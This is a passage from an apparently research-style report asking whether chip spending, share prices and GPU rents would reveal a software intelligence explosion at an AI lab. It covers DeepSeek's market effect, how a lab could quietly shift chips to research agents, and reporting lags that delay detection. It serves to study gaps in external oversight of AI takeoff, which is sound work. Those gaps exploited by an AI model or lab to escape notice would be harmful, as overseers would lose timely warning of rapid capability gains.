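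After adjusting for size, industry and other characteristics, Zhao found that the likely users' shares returned 1.2% more than those of the other companies. The developers and hardware makers, which Zhao analyzed separately, had an average abnormal return of −4.6%. Zhao found no significant difference in two placebo tests, one that sorted companies by how often they discussed tariffs and one that used the days before R1's release. The likely users kept their advantage over the following month, so the effect was not just a brief overreaction.

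Zhao converts the 1.2% into a gain of about $200 billion for the 733 companies. The study measures only the difference between these companies and a comparison group, so this calculation assumes that DeepSeek did not affect the comparison group's value. Even on that assumption, the gain would be about a third of what Nvidia alone lost in a day. Zhao acknowledges that the returns could reflect excitement about AI rather than a careful judgment of its value, though the likely users were more likely to discuss adopting DeepSeek or similar models on later earnings calls.

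### Fewer chips or more customers

Pessimists argued that hyperscalers had based their budgets on the cost of building AI with older methods. If a company could now train a leading model with far fewer chips, those budgets were too large. An investment manager quoted by Fortune warned that DeepSeek could "derail the investment case for the entire AI supply chain", because the chain depended on heavy spending by a handful of companies.

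Other analysts drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Confino (2025), in *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff*, quotes research notes from the day of the selloff. An analyst at Mizuho thought cheaper AI could reach a much larger market, and one at Raymond James expected more efficient training and deployment to increase demand for compute. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, argued similarly when defending the company's budget, according to Computing's *Alphabet’s $75 billion AI bet spooks investors as cloud growth slows*. In the terms of the previous section, all three expected a price elasticity of demand above one.

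Brian Colello, a strategist at Morningstar, argued that buyers already wanted more AI chips than the industry could supply. He expected them to keep buying all they could get, even if more efficient models let them do more with each chip. This argument does not depend on elasticity. If the shortage is large enough, efficiency can reduce the number of chips people want for some time before it reduces the number they buy.

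Some early evidence went against the pessimists. Four days after the selloff, Patel and colleagues wrote that demand for DeepSeek's models had already noticeably raised the prices of Nvidia's H100 chips and the newer H200s. They thought people exaggerated the Jevons paradox, but they considered it closer to the truth than the idea that the world now had too many chips.

### What the chip buyers did next

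Two days after the selloff, Meta (2025) told investors to expect $60 billion to $65 billion of capital spending that year, up from $39.2 billion in 2024. On February 4 Alphabet announced plans to spend about $75 billion, up from $52.5 billion in 2024 (Cyprus Mail, *Alphabet plans massive capex hike, reports cloud revenue growth slowed*, 2025) and more than the roughly $58 billion analysts had expected (Fortune, 2025). Microsoft was planning to spend about $80 billion on AI data centers in the fiscal year then under way, according to CFO Dive.

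These figures are good evidence that the hyperscalers did not panic, but they only weakly support the claim that DeepSeek made them want more chips, because companies plan data centers long in advance. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had announced Meta's plans for new computing capacity the week before the selloff. He said on the earnings call that it was probably too early to have a strong opinion about what DeepSeek meant for Meta (reproduced in Steiner 2025, *Zuckerberg says he’s focused on growing Facebook’s ‘cultural influence’*).

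Alphabet's shares fell about 8% in after-hours trading after it announced a bigger budget, though disappointing cloud revenue was part of the reason. Eight days earlier, investors had sold chipmakers because they feared that hyperscalers would spend less. Both reactions make sense if investors thought much of the spending was unnecessary, but they show how hard it is to infer future spending from share prices.

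Later figures are more informative because companies had had time to change their plans. Meta's accounts for 2025 imply capital spending of about $72 billion, above the top of its January range and 84% more than in 2024. Nvidia's revenue for the three months to April 2026 was $82 billion, up from $44 billion a year earlier, according to Taboga. The selloff was therefore a very poor predictor of spending on chips.

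### Why the later growth does not settle the argument

Taboga calls this growth the Jevons paradox in practice. The evidence can't support that conclusion, because nobody knows how much companies would have spent without DeepSeek's methods.

The formula from the previous section shows that the same growth in Nvidia's revenue could have very different causes. Suppose software efficiency tripled over the year in which that revenue grew by 86%, and treat the revenue as a rough measure of spending on compute. At a price elasticity of 1.5, greater efficiency would have raised spending by 73%, and demand at any given price would have had to grow by only 8% to explain the rest. At an elasticity of 0.7, greater efficiency would have cut spending by 28%, and demand at any given price would have had to grow 2.6-fold. Revenue growth alone therefore doesn't show whether efficiency raised or lowered spending.

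Demand at a given price did grow. Models improved, and customers moved toward reasoning models and agents, which use many more tokens for each task. R1 was partly an example of this trend. It used V3's design, which reduced the compute needed for each token, but its training taught it to write long chains of reasoning, which raised the number of tokens in each answer.

Data from OpenRouter suggest that cheap models did not drive the growth in usage during the year after R1's release. Taboga estimates that weekly usage rose from 0.53 trillion to 7.49 trillion tokens over that year. The share going to closed models from four leading US developers fell only from 64% to 62%, so usage of these expensive models grew almost as fast as usage of the cheap alternatives. Their share had dropped to 23% by July 2026, but that was eighteen months after the selloff. DeepSeek may still have contributed to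 growth earlier by forcing its rivals to cut their prices or by giving them methods to copy.

### A second Chinese model with a different market reaction

In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released a model called Kimi K3 that also came close to the best American ones. The stock market fell by about the same amount as it had after R1, but different companies bore the largest losses. Taboga's comparison uses price changes between the close on the first day and the close on the last day of each period:

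| | DeepSeek R1, January 24–27, 2025 | Kimi K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | no data | −35.1% |

Taboga attributes the difference to what investors learned from each release. R1 came with a claim that leading AI needed much less compute, so the losses fell on companies that supply compute. Kimi K3 came with no such claim. Running a standard set of benchmarks on it cost $2,437, which was 29% less than with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but 3.8 times as much as with xAI's Grok 4.5. Investors learned that customers had one more supplier of near-frontier AI at roughly the existing price. That hurts other suppliers, particularly those without a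 large business around their models. Zhipu AI had the highest-scoring downloadable model until K3 arrived. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop AI models but have many other sources of income, lost little.

Meta's share price fits this account. R1 offered Meta a cheaper way to build the AI in its own products, and Meta's shares rose. K3 offered a much smaller saving and added a competitor, and Meta's shares fell. But Taboga's data has no January 2025 share prices for Zhipu AI and MiniMax, so we can't tell whether R1 would have hurt them as much. The account also doesn't easily explain why Nvidia fell 4.6%, since another supplier of models gives investors no obvious reason to sell Nvidia.

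Taboga warns against treating any of these numbers as the effect of a model release. Both periods fell in an earnings season, and the choice of dates was somewhat arbitrary. In July 2026, investors were also reassessing semiconductor stocks, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Other news could have made the losses larger or smaller, so the declines don't even set an upper limit on what the models caused. The explanation about suppliers is only a plausible reading of the pattern, because there are just two releases to compare.

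Moonshot's experience after releasing K3 is more direct evidence about demand for chips. Within days, the company had to stop accepting new subscribers because demand for the model exceeded its computing capacity. This shortage came just after investors had marked down the companies that sell compute.

### Chip shares as a signal of software progress

The size of the selloff was a poor measure of the advance that triggered it. Epoch AI's best guess was that DeepSeek remained about six months behind the leading American developers in software efficiency. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls fourfold each year, and they were not surprised that V3 could beat GPT-4o, which was by then more than half a year old. So the largest one-day loss in US stock market history followed an advance that was roughly on trend. Investors were surprised that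 a small Chinese company had made the advance and had published the cost.

The direction of the move was no more reliable. Nvidia's shares fell on news of better software, and then its customers bought far more chips. A software intelligence explosion could produce the same sequence on a larger scale, because proof that existing chips can do much more work would give investors a reason to sell chipmakers' shares just as AI companies gained new uses for chips. Chip shares could also rise, if investors had learned from 2025 to expect more demand. A sharp move either way would be a reason to look into what AI developers had achieved, but its direction would not show whether spending was about to rise or fall.

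Investors could react to R1 only because DeepSeek had published the model, its price and the cost of training V3. If a lab made a similar advance and used it only for its own research, investors would have no information to trade on.

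## Could a lab begin with the chips it already has, unseen from outside?

Whether outsiders noticed a lab privately improving its software would depend largely on where it got the compute for its automated researchers. A lab's chips do several kinds of work, some much easier to see from outside than others.

### How a lab divides its compute

The most visible use of a lab's chips is running models for customers, which brings in revenue at published prices. Final training runs become visible when the lab releases the resulting models, and outsiders can often estimate how much compute each run took. Experiments are much harder to see. They include running trials at various scales, generating artificial training data, and training models that the lab never releases. The newest use is running research agents, which are copies of the lab's own models that write code, launch experiments and monitor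 training runs for its staff.

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had spent almost $7 billion on rented compute in the previous year, including about $5 billion on research and development and $1.8 billion on inference. Epoch attributed only about $500 million, or a tenth of the research and development spending, to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released, and the rest of that spending to experiments and other research.

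The totals come from documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024 and journalists later saw. They include a projection for the last quarter of the year, and Epoch AI had to guess how OpenAI spread some research costs over several years. Epoch AI made its own estimate of what the training runs cost. GPT-4.5, by far the most expensive, probably used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Even at the top of all three ranges, the run would have cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the research and development total. The finding that most of this compute went to something other than final training runs is therefore fairly secure, although the 10% figure is rough.

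Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the exercise for two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their research compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong. Final training runs took 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, against 9.6% at OpenAI. Companies behind the frontier might need fewer experiments because they can copy what works. MiniMax's figure fits that explanation, but Z.ai's doesn't, and MiniMax's drops to about 12% without a single family of video models. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the actual computation is probably somewhat smaller than their share of spending.

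This division makes released models a poor guide to how much compute a lab uses for research. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose about 80%, from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

### A 100-fold shift toward research agents

None of these estimates separates research agents from experiments. Cunningham and colleagues say one of the biggest unknowns in studying self-improving AI is how labs divide their research budgets among staff, data, experiments and inference.

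OpenAI has published one figure on how quickly the division can change. According to *GPT‑5.6* (2026), its announcement of that family of models, the share of research compute devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. The share must therefore have started at 1% or less, but OpenAI gave neither the starting nor the final share. The final share was probably still small, since even October's heavier agent use came to only a little over 1% of OpenAI's compute budget for every thousand researchers. OpenAI cautions that such figures measure adoption and don't by themselves measure research progress.

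A hypothetical lab illustrates such a shift at a larger scale. It rents 500,000 chips, half for customers and half for research. At first, 500 of the research chips run agents. Six months later, 50,000 do, and the lab has taken the additional chips from experiments.

| Use | Chips before | Chips after |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Final training runs | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Experiments and other research | 224,500 | 175,000 |
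| Research agents | 500 | 50,000 |
| Total | 500,000 | 500,000 |

The lab has bought nothing. Its rent is the same, its cloud provider has no reason to order chips for it, and its customers get the same service.

Research could still speed up substantially. If the lab has 1,000 human researchers and each chip running agents does a tenth of a researcher's work, research labor rises from the equivalent of 1,050 people to 6,000, while compute for experiments falls by 22%. With the production function used earlier for the compute bottleneck, research goes 2.1 times as fast if the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute is one, and 1.4 times as fast if it is 0.5.

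However, reallocating chips can raise the pace of research only so far. At an elasticity of one, the pace peaks at 2.4 times the original, when the lab assigns about 107,500 chips to agents. At an elasticity of 0.5, it peaks at about 32,000 chips, so the lab in the table has already taken slightly too many from experiments. To go faster, the lab needs more chips or better software, which would let each chip do more of a researcher's work. A software intelligence explosion would supply the better software, and reallocation would speed it up at the start.

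### How quickly chips change jobs

OpenAI's data for August 2026 give an unusually clear view of chips moving between uses. That month OpenAI restricted where its staff could run one class of models, called Astra. OpenAI reports that in the following week, the allocation of chips to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores) fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models for the same purpose rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decline.

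Those percentages imply that Astra-class models went from using about a quarter of the chips in these workloads to about a tenth a week later. The total fell by only about 2%, so roughly an eighth of the compute in this part of OpenAI's research moved to other uses within a week, and nobody outside the company could have detected the shift from the total. OpenAI concludes that compute is "valuable and flexible" and will be put to other uses when a lab restricts one.

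This was a move between similar kinds of work, since both sets of chips were training models by reinforcement learning. Switching chips to other work can be harder. A large training run, for example, needs many thousands of closely connected chips, which a lab can't assemble from spare capacity scattered across data centers. But switching chips to research agents is among the easiest moves. Running an agent for a researcher is technically much the same as running one for a customer, so the chips and software that serve customers can do it with little change. A lab could even run more agents at night, when customers use its models less, without taking capacity from them.

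### What outsiders might notice

What outsiders can see depends on which work the lab takes the chips from. If it takes them from experiments, as in the invented example, there may be no trace until better models appear. If it takes them from final training runs, products may come out late or improve less than expected. A late product is weak evidence, though, because labs also delay releases for safety tests or after a training run goes badly. A lab might also keep a strong model for its own use. Second Thoughts points out that in spring 2026 Anthropic's own engineers could use its best model, Mythos, for general work, while outsiders could use it only for cybersecurity.

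Diverting chips from serving customers should leave more signs. The lab would have to tighten usage limits, raise prices, accept slower or less reliable service, or turn new customers away, and its revenue would grow more slowly.

Many of these signs appeared in the first half of 2026. Second Thoughts describes how AI companies, particularly Anthropic, tightened usage limits and moved from flat subscriptions toward charging by use. Anthropic's services failed often. At least three times, Anthropic accidentally made its coding agent worse while trying to free up computing capacity, and one of these problems lasted more than a month. The essay attributes the shortage to customers, whose agents can work for hours on a single request. Customer demand for agents was growing fast enough to explain the shortage by itself. But if a lab had quietly moved a tenth of its chips to research, customers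 would have had the same complaints and could not have identified the cause.

Better software can also hide a diversion of chips to research. If the invented lab cut the cost of serving its models by 20%, as OpenAI did, it could serve its customers with 200,000 chips and give the other 50,000 to research agents, without making anyone wait longer or pay more. Experiments would keep all their chips, so research would speed up more than in the table, to 2.4 times the original pace at an elasticity of 1 and 1.7 times at 0.5. The only outward sign would be the absence of a change that the savings could have paid for, such as a price cut or higher usage limits.

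Even a visible diversion might be brief. If the lab took 50,000 chips from customers without any gain in efficiency, customer capacity would fall by 20%. If that capacity were growing as fast as the world's supply of new chips, the lab would make up the loss in about three months. Outsiders would see one quarter without growth in capacity, which a delayed data center could equally well explain.

New rental contracts are easier to see because the companies often announce them, though they seldom say what the chips are for. Renting can also raise one lab's compute without anyone buying a chip. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX, which built huge data centers for its own models, now rents some of this capacity to Anthropic and Google. A lab that wanted more compute for its agents could sign a similar contract and take over chips that are already running. The chip purchase would have appeared in SpaceX's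 accounts long before.

### Why a lab that diverts chips would soon want more

The best argument against a long unseen phase is that a lab gives up revenue when it runs research agents on chips that could serve customers. This applies when demand for the lab's models is outgrowing its capacity, as it was at OpenAI in July 2026.

OpenAI's 2024 finances give a rough idea of how much revenue a lab would lose by moving chips from customers to research. Epoch AI puts its revenue at about $3.7 billion and its inference costs at $1.8 billion, so each dollar of compute for customers brought in about two dollars. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, moving it to research would cost the lab about $4 an hour in lost revenue. A sensible lab would do this only if it expected the research to be worth at least that much, in which case it should also be glad to rent another chip for $2. A lab that gains from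 diverting chips should therefore soon want more of them, and its orders would eventually show up in its suppliers' capital spending.

The two-to-one ratio is an average from 2024, and the least profitable customers bring in much less. Many people use AI models for free, and a lab could cut their usage limits at little immediate cost.

A lab that took chips from its experiments would probably still want more chips, even if it gave up its least promising experiments first. In the invented lab, research labor has grown almost sixfold and experiments have lost a fifth of their compute, so each remaining experimental chip adds about three times as much to the pace of research as before, whether the elasticity is 0.5 or one. The lab's researchers would be competing for chips within weeks.

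Outsiders might not see a jump in orders, because AI labs are already growing so fast that they can meet a large new need from planned deliveries. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. If the invented lab's fleet grew at that rate, it would gain about 366,000 chips in six months, more than seven times as many as its new agents use. The lab could run all of these agents on chips it had ordered for customers. It would spend more than planned only if the agents' needs outgrew these deliveries, or if it ordered more chips to replace those it had diverted from customers.

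A lab may also be unable to buy the chips it wants. When suppliers have sold all they can make, the lab's extra demand pushes up rents or takes chips away from other buyers, and total purchases stay the same. The opportunity cost is therefore a good reason to expect a lab to want more chips soon after it began, but a weaker reason to expect a visible rise in total spending.

### Agent use has outgrown chip capacity

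OpenAI's own use of agents in late 2025 and 2026 grew far faster than any lab could add chips, according to all the figures it has published on that use.

| Measure of agent use at OpenAI | Growth | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research compute going to coding agents | 100-fold in six months | 0.9 months |
| Median use in the research department, in tokens | 56-fold from November 2025 to June 2026 | 1.2 months |
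| All internal use of agents, in tokens | 22-fold in six months | 1.3 months |

OpenAI reported the increase in the research department's median use in a separate account of how its staff work. The monthly doubling Emberson found in October suggests that growth had not slowed much since.

The supply of chips grows much more steadily. The computing power sold worldwide doubles about every nine months. Even a lab that tripled its chips every year would have only 1.7 times as many after six months, so new chips can explain less than a doubling of agent use over that period. The 100-fold increase in the agents' share of research compute is by definition reallocation.

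This shift of compute toward automated research was real and very fast, but it did not show up in figures on chip purchases or data-center budgets. Outsiders know about it because OpenAI mentioned it in a product announcement. It also started from almost nothing, and much of it reflects a change in office habits. Over the same months, median use rose 32-fold in OpenAI's customer support department and 13-fold in its legal department, where nobody was improving AI software. The episode shows that a lab can greatly expand its automated research without a visible purchase, but it is not evidence that a takeoff had begun.

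Growth at this speed also uses up a lab's existing chips quickly. If the invented lab's agents doubled their use of chips every month, they would go from 500 to 50,000 in a little under seven months. Two months later they would need 200,000 of the 250,000 research chips, leaving 50,000 for experiments. More efficient agents, chips diverted from customers or new deliveries could postpone that point. But as long as the agents' needs grow several times faster than the fleet, reallocation is enough for months rather than years. A software takeoff could fit within that period if its accelerating phase takes about three months, as in Davidson and Houlden's median case.

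### Who can see the allocation

The lab knows how all its chips are being used, since its staff decide which jobs run on them. Its cloud provider knows only some of this. The provider knows how many chips the lab rents and how much power they draw, and it may be able to tell a huge training run from other work by the pattern of power use and network traffic. It would have much more trouble telling whether an agent is working for a customer or for one of the lab's researchers. A provider that sells the lab's models through its own products, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's, also has its own record of part of the customer demand.

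External evaluators working inside a lab could check how it allocates its chips if their agreement gives them access to the records. They might not be free to publish what they find.

Investors, most government agencies, chipmakers and rival labs have to work from estimates of a lab's total compute, which can be quite good. For example, OpenAI disclosed the power capacity of its data centers, and Epoch AI used it to estimate the company's total compute. But the same capacity can run any mixture of customers' requests, experiments and research agents.

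Stock-market filings reveal a little more. Companies with public accounts generally report the cost of serving customers separately from research and development, so a large move of chips from customers to research could show up as a jump in research costs. A move from experiments to agents would not, because both count as research and development. Denain and Wu call such filings their best source so far, but the Chinese companies' filings gave only totals for research compute. Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of final training runs from public information about the models. That method can't measure research agents, because they don't leave a released model to base an estimate on.

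## Would spending data arrive in time?

A lab that has run out of chips to reallocate has to get more, and the purchase will eventually appear in some company's accounts. How soon it appears depends on whether anyone has chips ready to deliver, how the buyer records the purchase, and when the buyer next reports.

### From decision to accounts

Suppose a cloud company's board approves $10 billion for AI servers because a lab wants to run more research agents. The table gives rough times for each step that follows.

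| Step | Time it takes | Where outsiders could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Board approval | Days or weeks | Nowhere, unless the company changes its guidance |
| Signed order | Weeks, for a buyer with an existing supplier | Purchase commitments |
| Delivery | Weeks from stock, many months if the supplier still has to make the chips | Assets on the balance sheet |
| Payment | Often a month or two after delivery | Cash capital spending |
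| Power-on | Weeks in a finished data center, years if the company still has to build one | Depreciation, which slowly reduces profit |

An order for servers isn't yet capital spending, because the company has received nothing and may have paid only a deposit. Even after delivery, the timing depends on which figure an observer follows. If the servers arrive in March and the company pays for them in May, they count toward its assets in the first quarter, but the payment doesn't appear in its cash capital spending until the second.

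Buildings are the slowest part of adding compute. Fitzgerald reports that Meta will start paying rent on its Texas data centers in 2028 and its Louisiana ones in 2029. A company that suddenly needs more compute can therefore install chips quickly only at sites, owned or rented, where construction began long before.

### Guidance, commitments and cash

Managers can update guidance at the first earnings call after they change their plans, but it normally covers only the current year. Signed commitments can run for many years. Cash capital spending records what the company has already paid.

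For servers due this year, guidance and commitments usually rise in the same quarterly report. For a data center due in three years, commitments rise first because annual guidance doesn't cover that period. In both cases, cash payments come last, apart from deposits.

It is hard to estimate future capital spending from purchase commitments. Google's $924 billion of purchase commitments is about 18 times what it spent on capital assets in the third quarter of 2026. But its multiyear agreements also cover energy and inventory, and Google now sells systems built on its own AI chips to other companies. Parts for those systems are a cost of sales for Google and may become capital spending for the customer.

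### When companies report

Most companies listed in the United States must file a report with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, after each of the first three quarters of their financial year. The annual report covers the fourth quarter. According to the SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), larger companies have 40 days after a quarter ends to file their quarterly report, and smaller ones have 45.

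The main figures usually come out sooner, in an earnings release. Alphabet and Microsoft announced their third-quarter results on October 28, 2026, four weeks after the quarter ended (Miller 2026, *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*). Companies must also report certain important events within four business days, but moving chips from serving customers to research is unlikely to qualify.

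Guidance is the spending figure that can respond fastest to a takeoff, but US law doesn't require companies to give it or to hold earnings calls. A company that wanted to keep its plans from rivals could publish a wider range or stop giving one.

The lag could grow if the SEC adopts a rule it proposed in May 2026, which would let companies file one report on the first half of the year in place of the three quarterly ones. A company would make the choice in its annual report and couldn't switch back until the next one. The first-half report would be due around August 10 for a larger company whose half-year ends on June 30, according to Mondaq's *SEC Publishes Proposing Release on Semiannual Reporting*.

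If a company also stopped publishing voluntary quarterly results, its January to March spending would become public in late July or August instead of late April, as part of a six-month total. A 20% jump above trend in one quarter would raise that total by only about 10%.

The rule was still a proposal in late November 2026. Zach (2026) writes in *US regulators want to make corporate earnings reports less frequent* that no federal rule proposal has ever generated so much opposition. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) reports that a group of Wharton professors believes the SEC overstates the rule's benefits and understates its harms.

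Even if the SEC adopts the rule, the hyperscalers will probably keep publishing quarterly figures. In *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*, Cohen, Downes and colleagues (2026) expect many companies that switch to keep releasing quarterly results, at least at first, and think small companies are more likely than large ones to stop. The United Kingdom dropped its quarterly requirement in 2014, and by the end of 2015 fewer than 10% of companies had stopped issuing quarterly reports. The SEC estimates that switching would save a company $198,000 a year in direct costs, which is trivial for one that spends $51 billion a quarter on capital assets.

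Secrecy might be a stronger motive. The SEC notes that less frequent reports could delay the release of competitively sensitive information, and a company in a close race might not want its rivals to see a jump in its compute costs.

### What private labs disclose

A private lab doesn't have to publish quarterly accounts. Outsiders learn about its spending from leaks, its own announcements and its suppliers' accounts.

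Anthropic's public offering shows how long the wait for spending data can be. The company submitted a draft prospectus confidentially in June 2026 and announced the public filing on October 26 (Anthropic, 2026). According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the prospectus included quarterly compute costs from the start of 2025 to the middle of 2026. By the time of the public filing, the newest figures were 17 weeks old and the oldest were almost 19 months old. Anthropic now has to report regularly because its shares began trading on November 19 (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

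OpenAI also submitted a confidential draft in June, according to Law360's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic In Confidentially Filing IPO Plans*, but Parekh reports that its listing is now expected in 2027. If the SEC's rule is in force by then, OpenAI could choose semiannual reporting from the start, because the prospectus form would have the same check box.

SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, went public in June, and Google DeepMind and Meta's lab have long been parts of listed companies. OpenAI is therefore the only one of the five leading developers that no listed company's accounts cover in full. But company-wide accounts don't necessarily show what an AI lab within the company spends.

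Labs that need a lot of hardware have a reason to accept the added disclosure that comes with raising money from the public. Primack (2026) writes in *Anthropic files for its IPO* that the AI giants need more investment because their revenue isn't keeping pace with their spending. A lab that could make rapid progress on its existing chips would have less need to raise that money, and so less need to publish its accounts.

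### A takeoff that begins on January 5

Suppose a lab's AI systems start to accelerate its research on January 5. The first spending figures arrive about three or four weeks later, when the hyperscalers report on the previous quarter and give guidance for the new year. The hyperscalers will have largely settled their budgets for the new year before the acceleration began.

First-quarter results come out around April 28, 16 weeks after the start. Nearly the whole quarter falls within the takeoff, but most of the spending in it pays for equipment ordered earlier. Suppose the lab's cloud provider signs an extra order on March 1, receives the servers on September 1 and pays for them in October:

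- In late April, the provider's commitments rise, and it may raise its guidance.
- In late October, the servers appear among its assets in the third-quarter accounts.
- In late January of the next year, the payment appears in its cash capital spending, about 55 weeks after the takeoff began.

If the supplier had servers in stock, the payment could appear in late April or late July instead. The next table shows how far takeoffs of different lengths would have progressed by three dates.

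| Date | Latest spending data | Four-month takeoff | One-year takeoff | Three-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 28 (16 weeks) | January to March | One week left | 31% over | 10% over |
| July 5 (six months) | January to March | Ended two months ago | Half over | One sixth over |
| January 5 (one year) | July to September | Ended eight months ago | Just ending | One third over |

In the four-month case, the observer has a week to notice that guidance or commitments have risen and to work out why. At six months, no new quarterly results have come out since spring. At one year, the accounts show that the provider received more servers over the summer, well after the takeoff ended. The four-month case is plausible, since Davidson and Houlden give a roughly 40% chance of three years' progress within four months after full automation.

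In the one-year case, guidance could be useful because the April revision comes more than eight months before the takeoff ends, and the observer can check it against new guidance in July and October. Cash spending is much less useful because the payment for the extra servers becomes public only after the takeoff.

A three-year takeoff leaves enough time for spending data to be useful. After a year, the observer has actual spending figures for three quarters and can start to see whether higher guidance led to purchases. Two years of the takeoff remain, and some data centers that companies began building in response could open before it ends.

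These dates are fairly favorable to the observer, because a takeoff that starts on January 5 affects almost a full quarter. If it started in mid-February, data on the first full quarter would arrive in late July, about 23 weeks later. Spending also varies so much from quarter to quarter that a careful observer would want a second quarter of data before drawing conclusions. For the January 5 takeoff, that data would also arrive in late July, 29 weeks after the start, and chip rents and other prices may already have moved by then.

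### How guidance changed in 2026

The hyperscalers' guidance for 2026 shows how quickly plans can change and how easily an observer could misread the changes. These are Fitzgerald's figures, in billions of dollars:

| Company | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
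| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Part of the increase between January and July is uncertain because Microsoft's January figure is an estimate. The other three companies raised their guidance by about $53 billion, or 10%, measured from the middle of each range. So the hyperscalers can revise their budgets substantially within six months. OpenAI's 100-fold shift toward coding agents happened over roughly the same period, but an outsider could not have connected the two from the guidance.

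In October the top of the total range fell by $5 billion. Microsoft had cut its forecast because other companies were late in delivering computing capacity to it, while Meta had raised the bottom of its range. An observer who saw only the total might have mistaken the supply delay for weakening demand for AI. During a takeoff, the hyperscalers could similarly lower their guidance just as demand was rising fastest, if labs suddenly wanted far more compute while data centers were running late.

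Guidance is also hard to compare with actual spending. The four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, so the October guidance implies $205 billion to $225 billion in the fourth quarter, about the same as in the third. But Google's figures imply that its spending will rise 23% to 42% in the fourth quarter, and Meta's imply a rise of 41% to 70%. The total can be right only if Amazon and Microsoft cut their combined spending by about 25%, and Amazon has not announced a plan to cut.

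More likely, the figures measure different things. Amazon's guidance, for example, covers cash spending, while Fitzgerald's count of what Amazon has spent includes finance leases. The gap is about $30 billion. Suppliers might have to spend that much on hardware if OpenAI wanted 20% more compute than planned, so an observer could easily confuse a gap like this with extra hardware spending.

Guidance for the following year is even vaguer. In October the companies described their 2027 spending in phrases such as "increase significantly" and "meaningfully more". Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely, which would be about 37% more than in 2026, but the same phrases would also fit a 60% increase. The companies usually wait until January or February to give numbers.

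### Spending before a takeoff

Companies plan data centers years ahead, so if they expect automated research to need more compute, they could increase spending long before a takeoff begins rather than in response to it.

At the rate it was spending in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic would take 24 to 36 years to use up the compute it has already agreed to buy, depending on the estimate. It must expect to use far more compute than it does now, but the total doesn't show how much of that growth it expects to come from customers and how much from its own research, or whether those expectations are justified.

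Buying hardware in anticipation of a takeoff could also make the takeoff harder to see. Suppose a lab expects to automate its research in 2028 and signs contracts for a large data center in 2026. Commitments rise in 2026, construction spending rises in 2027, and the servers arrive in early 2028. If research then accelerates on schedule, the lab already has the chips it needs, and its suppliers' spending follows the published plan. An observer would have known for two years that the lab wanted more compute, but would see no sign in the spending data that the takeoff had begun.

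Companies also build expected software improvements into their budgets. Meta told investors in October that it expects to make its Muse AI more than ten times as cost-efficient to run within a year, and it raised the bottom of its spending range in the same report. Managers change their guidance when events differ from what they expected, so even a very large improvement in software might not change it if they had planned for one. If that improvement came a year late, spending would probably look the same until managers began to delay projects or cancel orders.

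## Would prices move before spending does?

Companies report their spending once a quarter, but some of the prices they pay can change every hour. A lab that suddenly needed more compute would have to outbid other users for existing chips. Chip rental prices could therefore rise months before anyone installed more chips.

### Why rents move first

The supply of chips grows quickly, but its pace depends on decisions companies made long before. The world's stock tripled during 2025, growing almost 10% a month. A buyer who wants to expand faster needs finished data centers as well as chips. In October 2026, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (*Datacenters 2027*) counted more than 24 gigawatts of data centers due in 2027 that were already in an advanced stage of construction. A lab that discovered a new need for compute that month could have competed for space in those buildings, but would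 have had trouble starting others in time.

Suppose that the number of chips users want at any given rent grows by a factor *D* while the stock grows by a factor *G*. If η is the price elasticity of demand for chips, rents change by a factor of

(*D*/*G*)^(1/η).

When the stock of hardware is fixed, a 10% increase in demand raises rents by 21% if the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, and by 5% if it is 2. Rents fall back when supply catches up, so even a permanent increase in demand may cause only a temporary rise.

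Demand for GPUs probably responds little to price in the short run. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), AI tools can be worth five to ten times what they cost. If so, GPU rents could rise a long way before users cut back. SemiAnalysis sells data on the chip market and helps arrange rentals, so it is well informed but has an interest in a busy market.

If OpenAI wanted 20% more compute than it was using in December 2025, it would need only about 2% of the world's AI chips, roughly what the industry adds in a week. But most chips are already under contract or in use by their owners. If only a tenth were available for new contracts, OpenAI would raise demand for those chips by 23%, and their rents would rise by about half at an elasticity of 0.5. Any order of that size would have the same effect, whatever the buyer's reason.

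### Chip rents in 2025 and 2026

The H100 has the longest public price record. The table's figures are in dollars per chip-hour and come from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The ranges cover the middle half of prices. "On-demand" means renting by the hour without a commitment.

| Period | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
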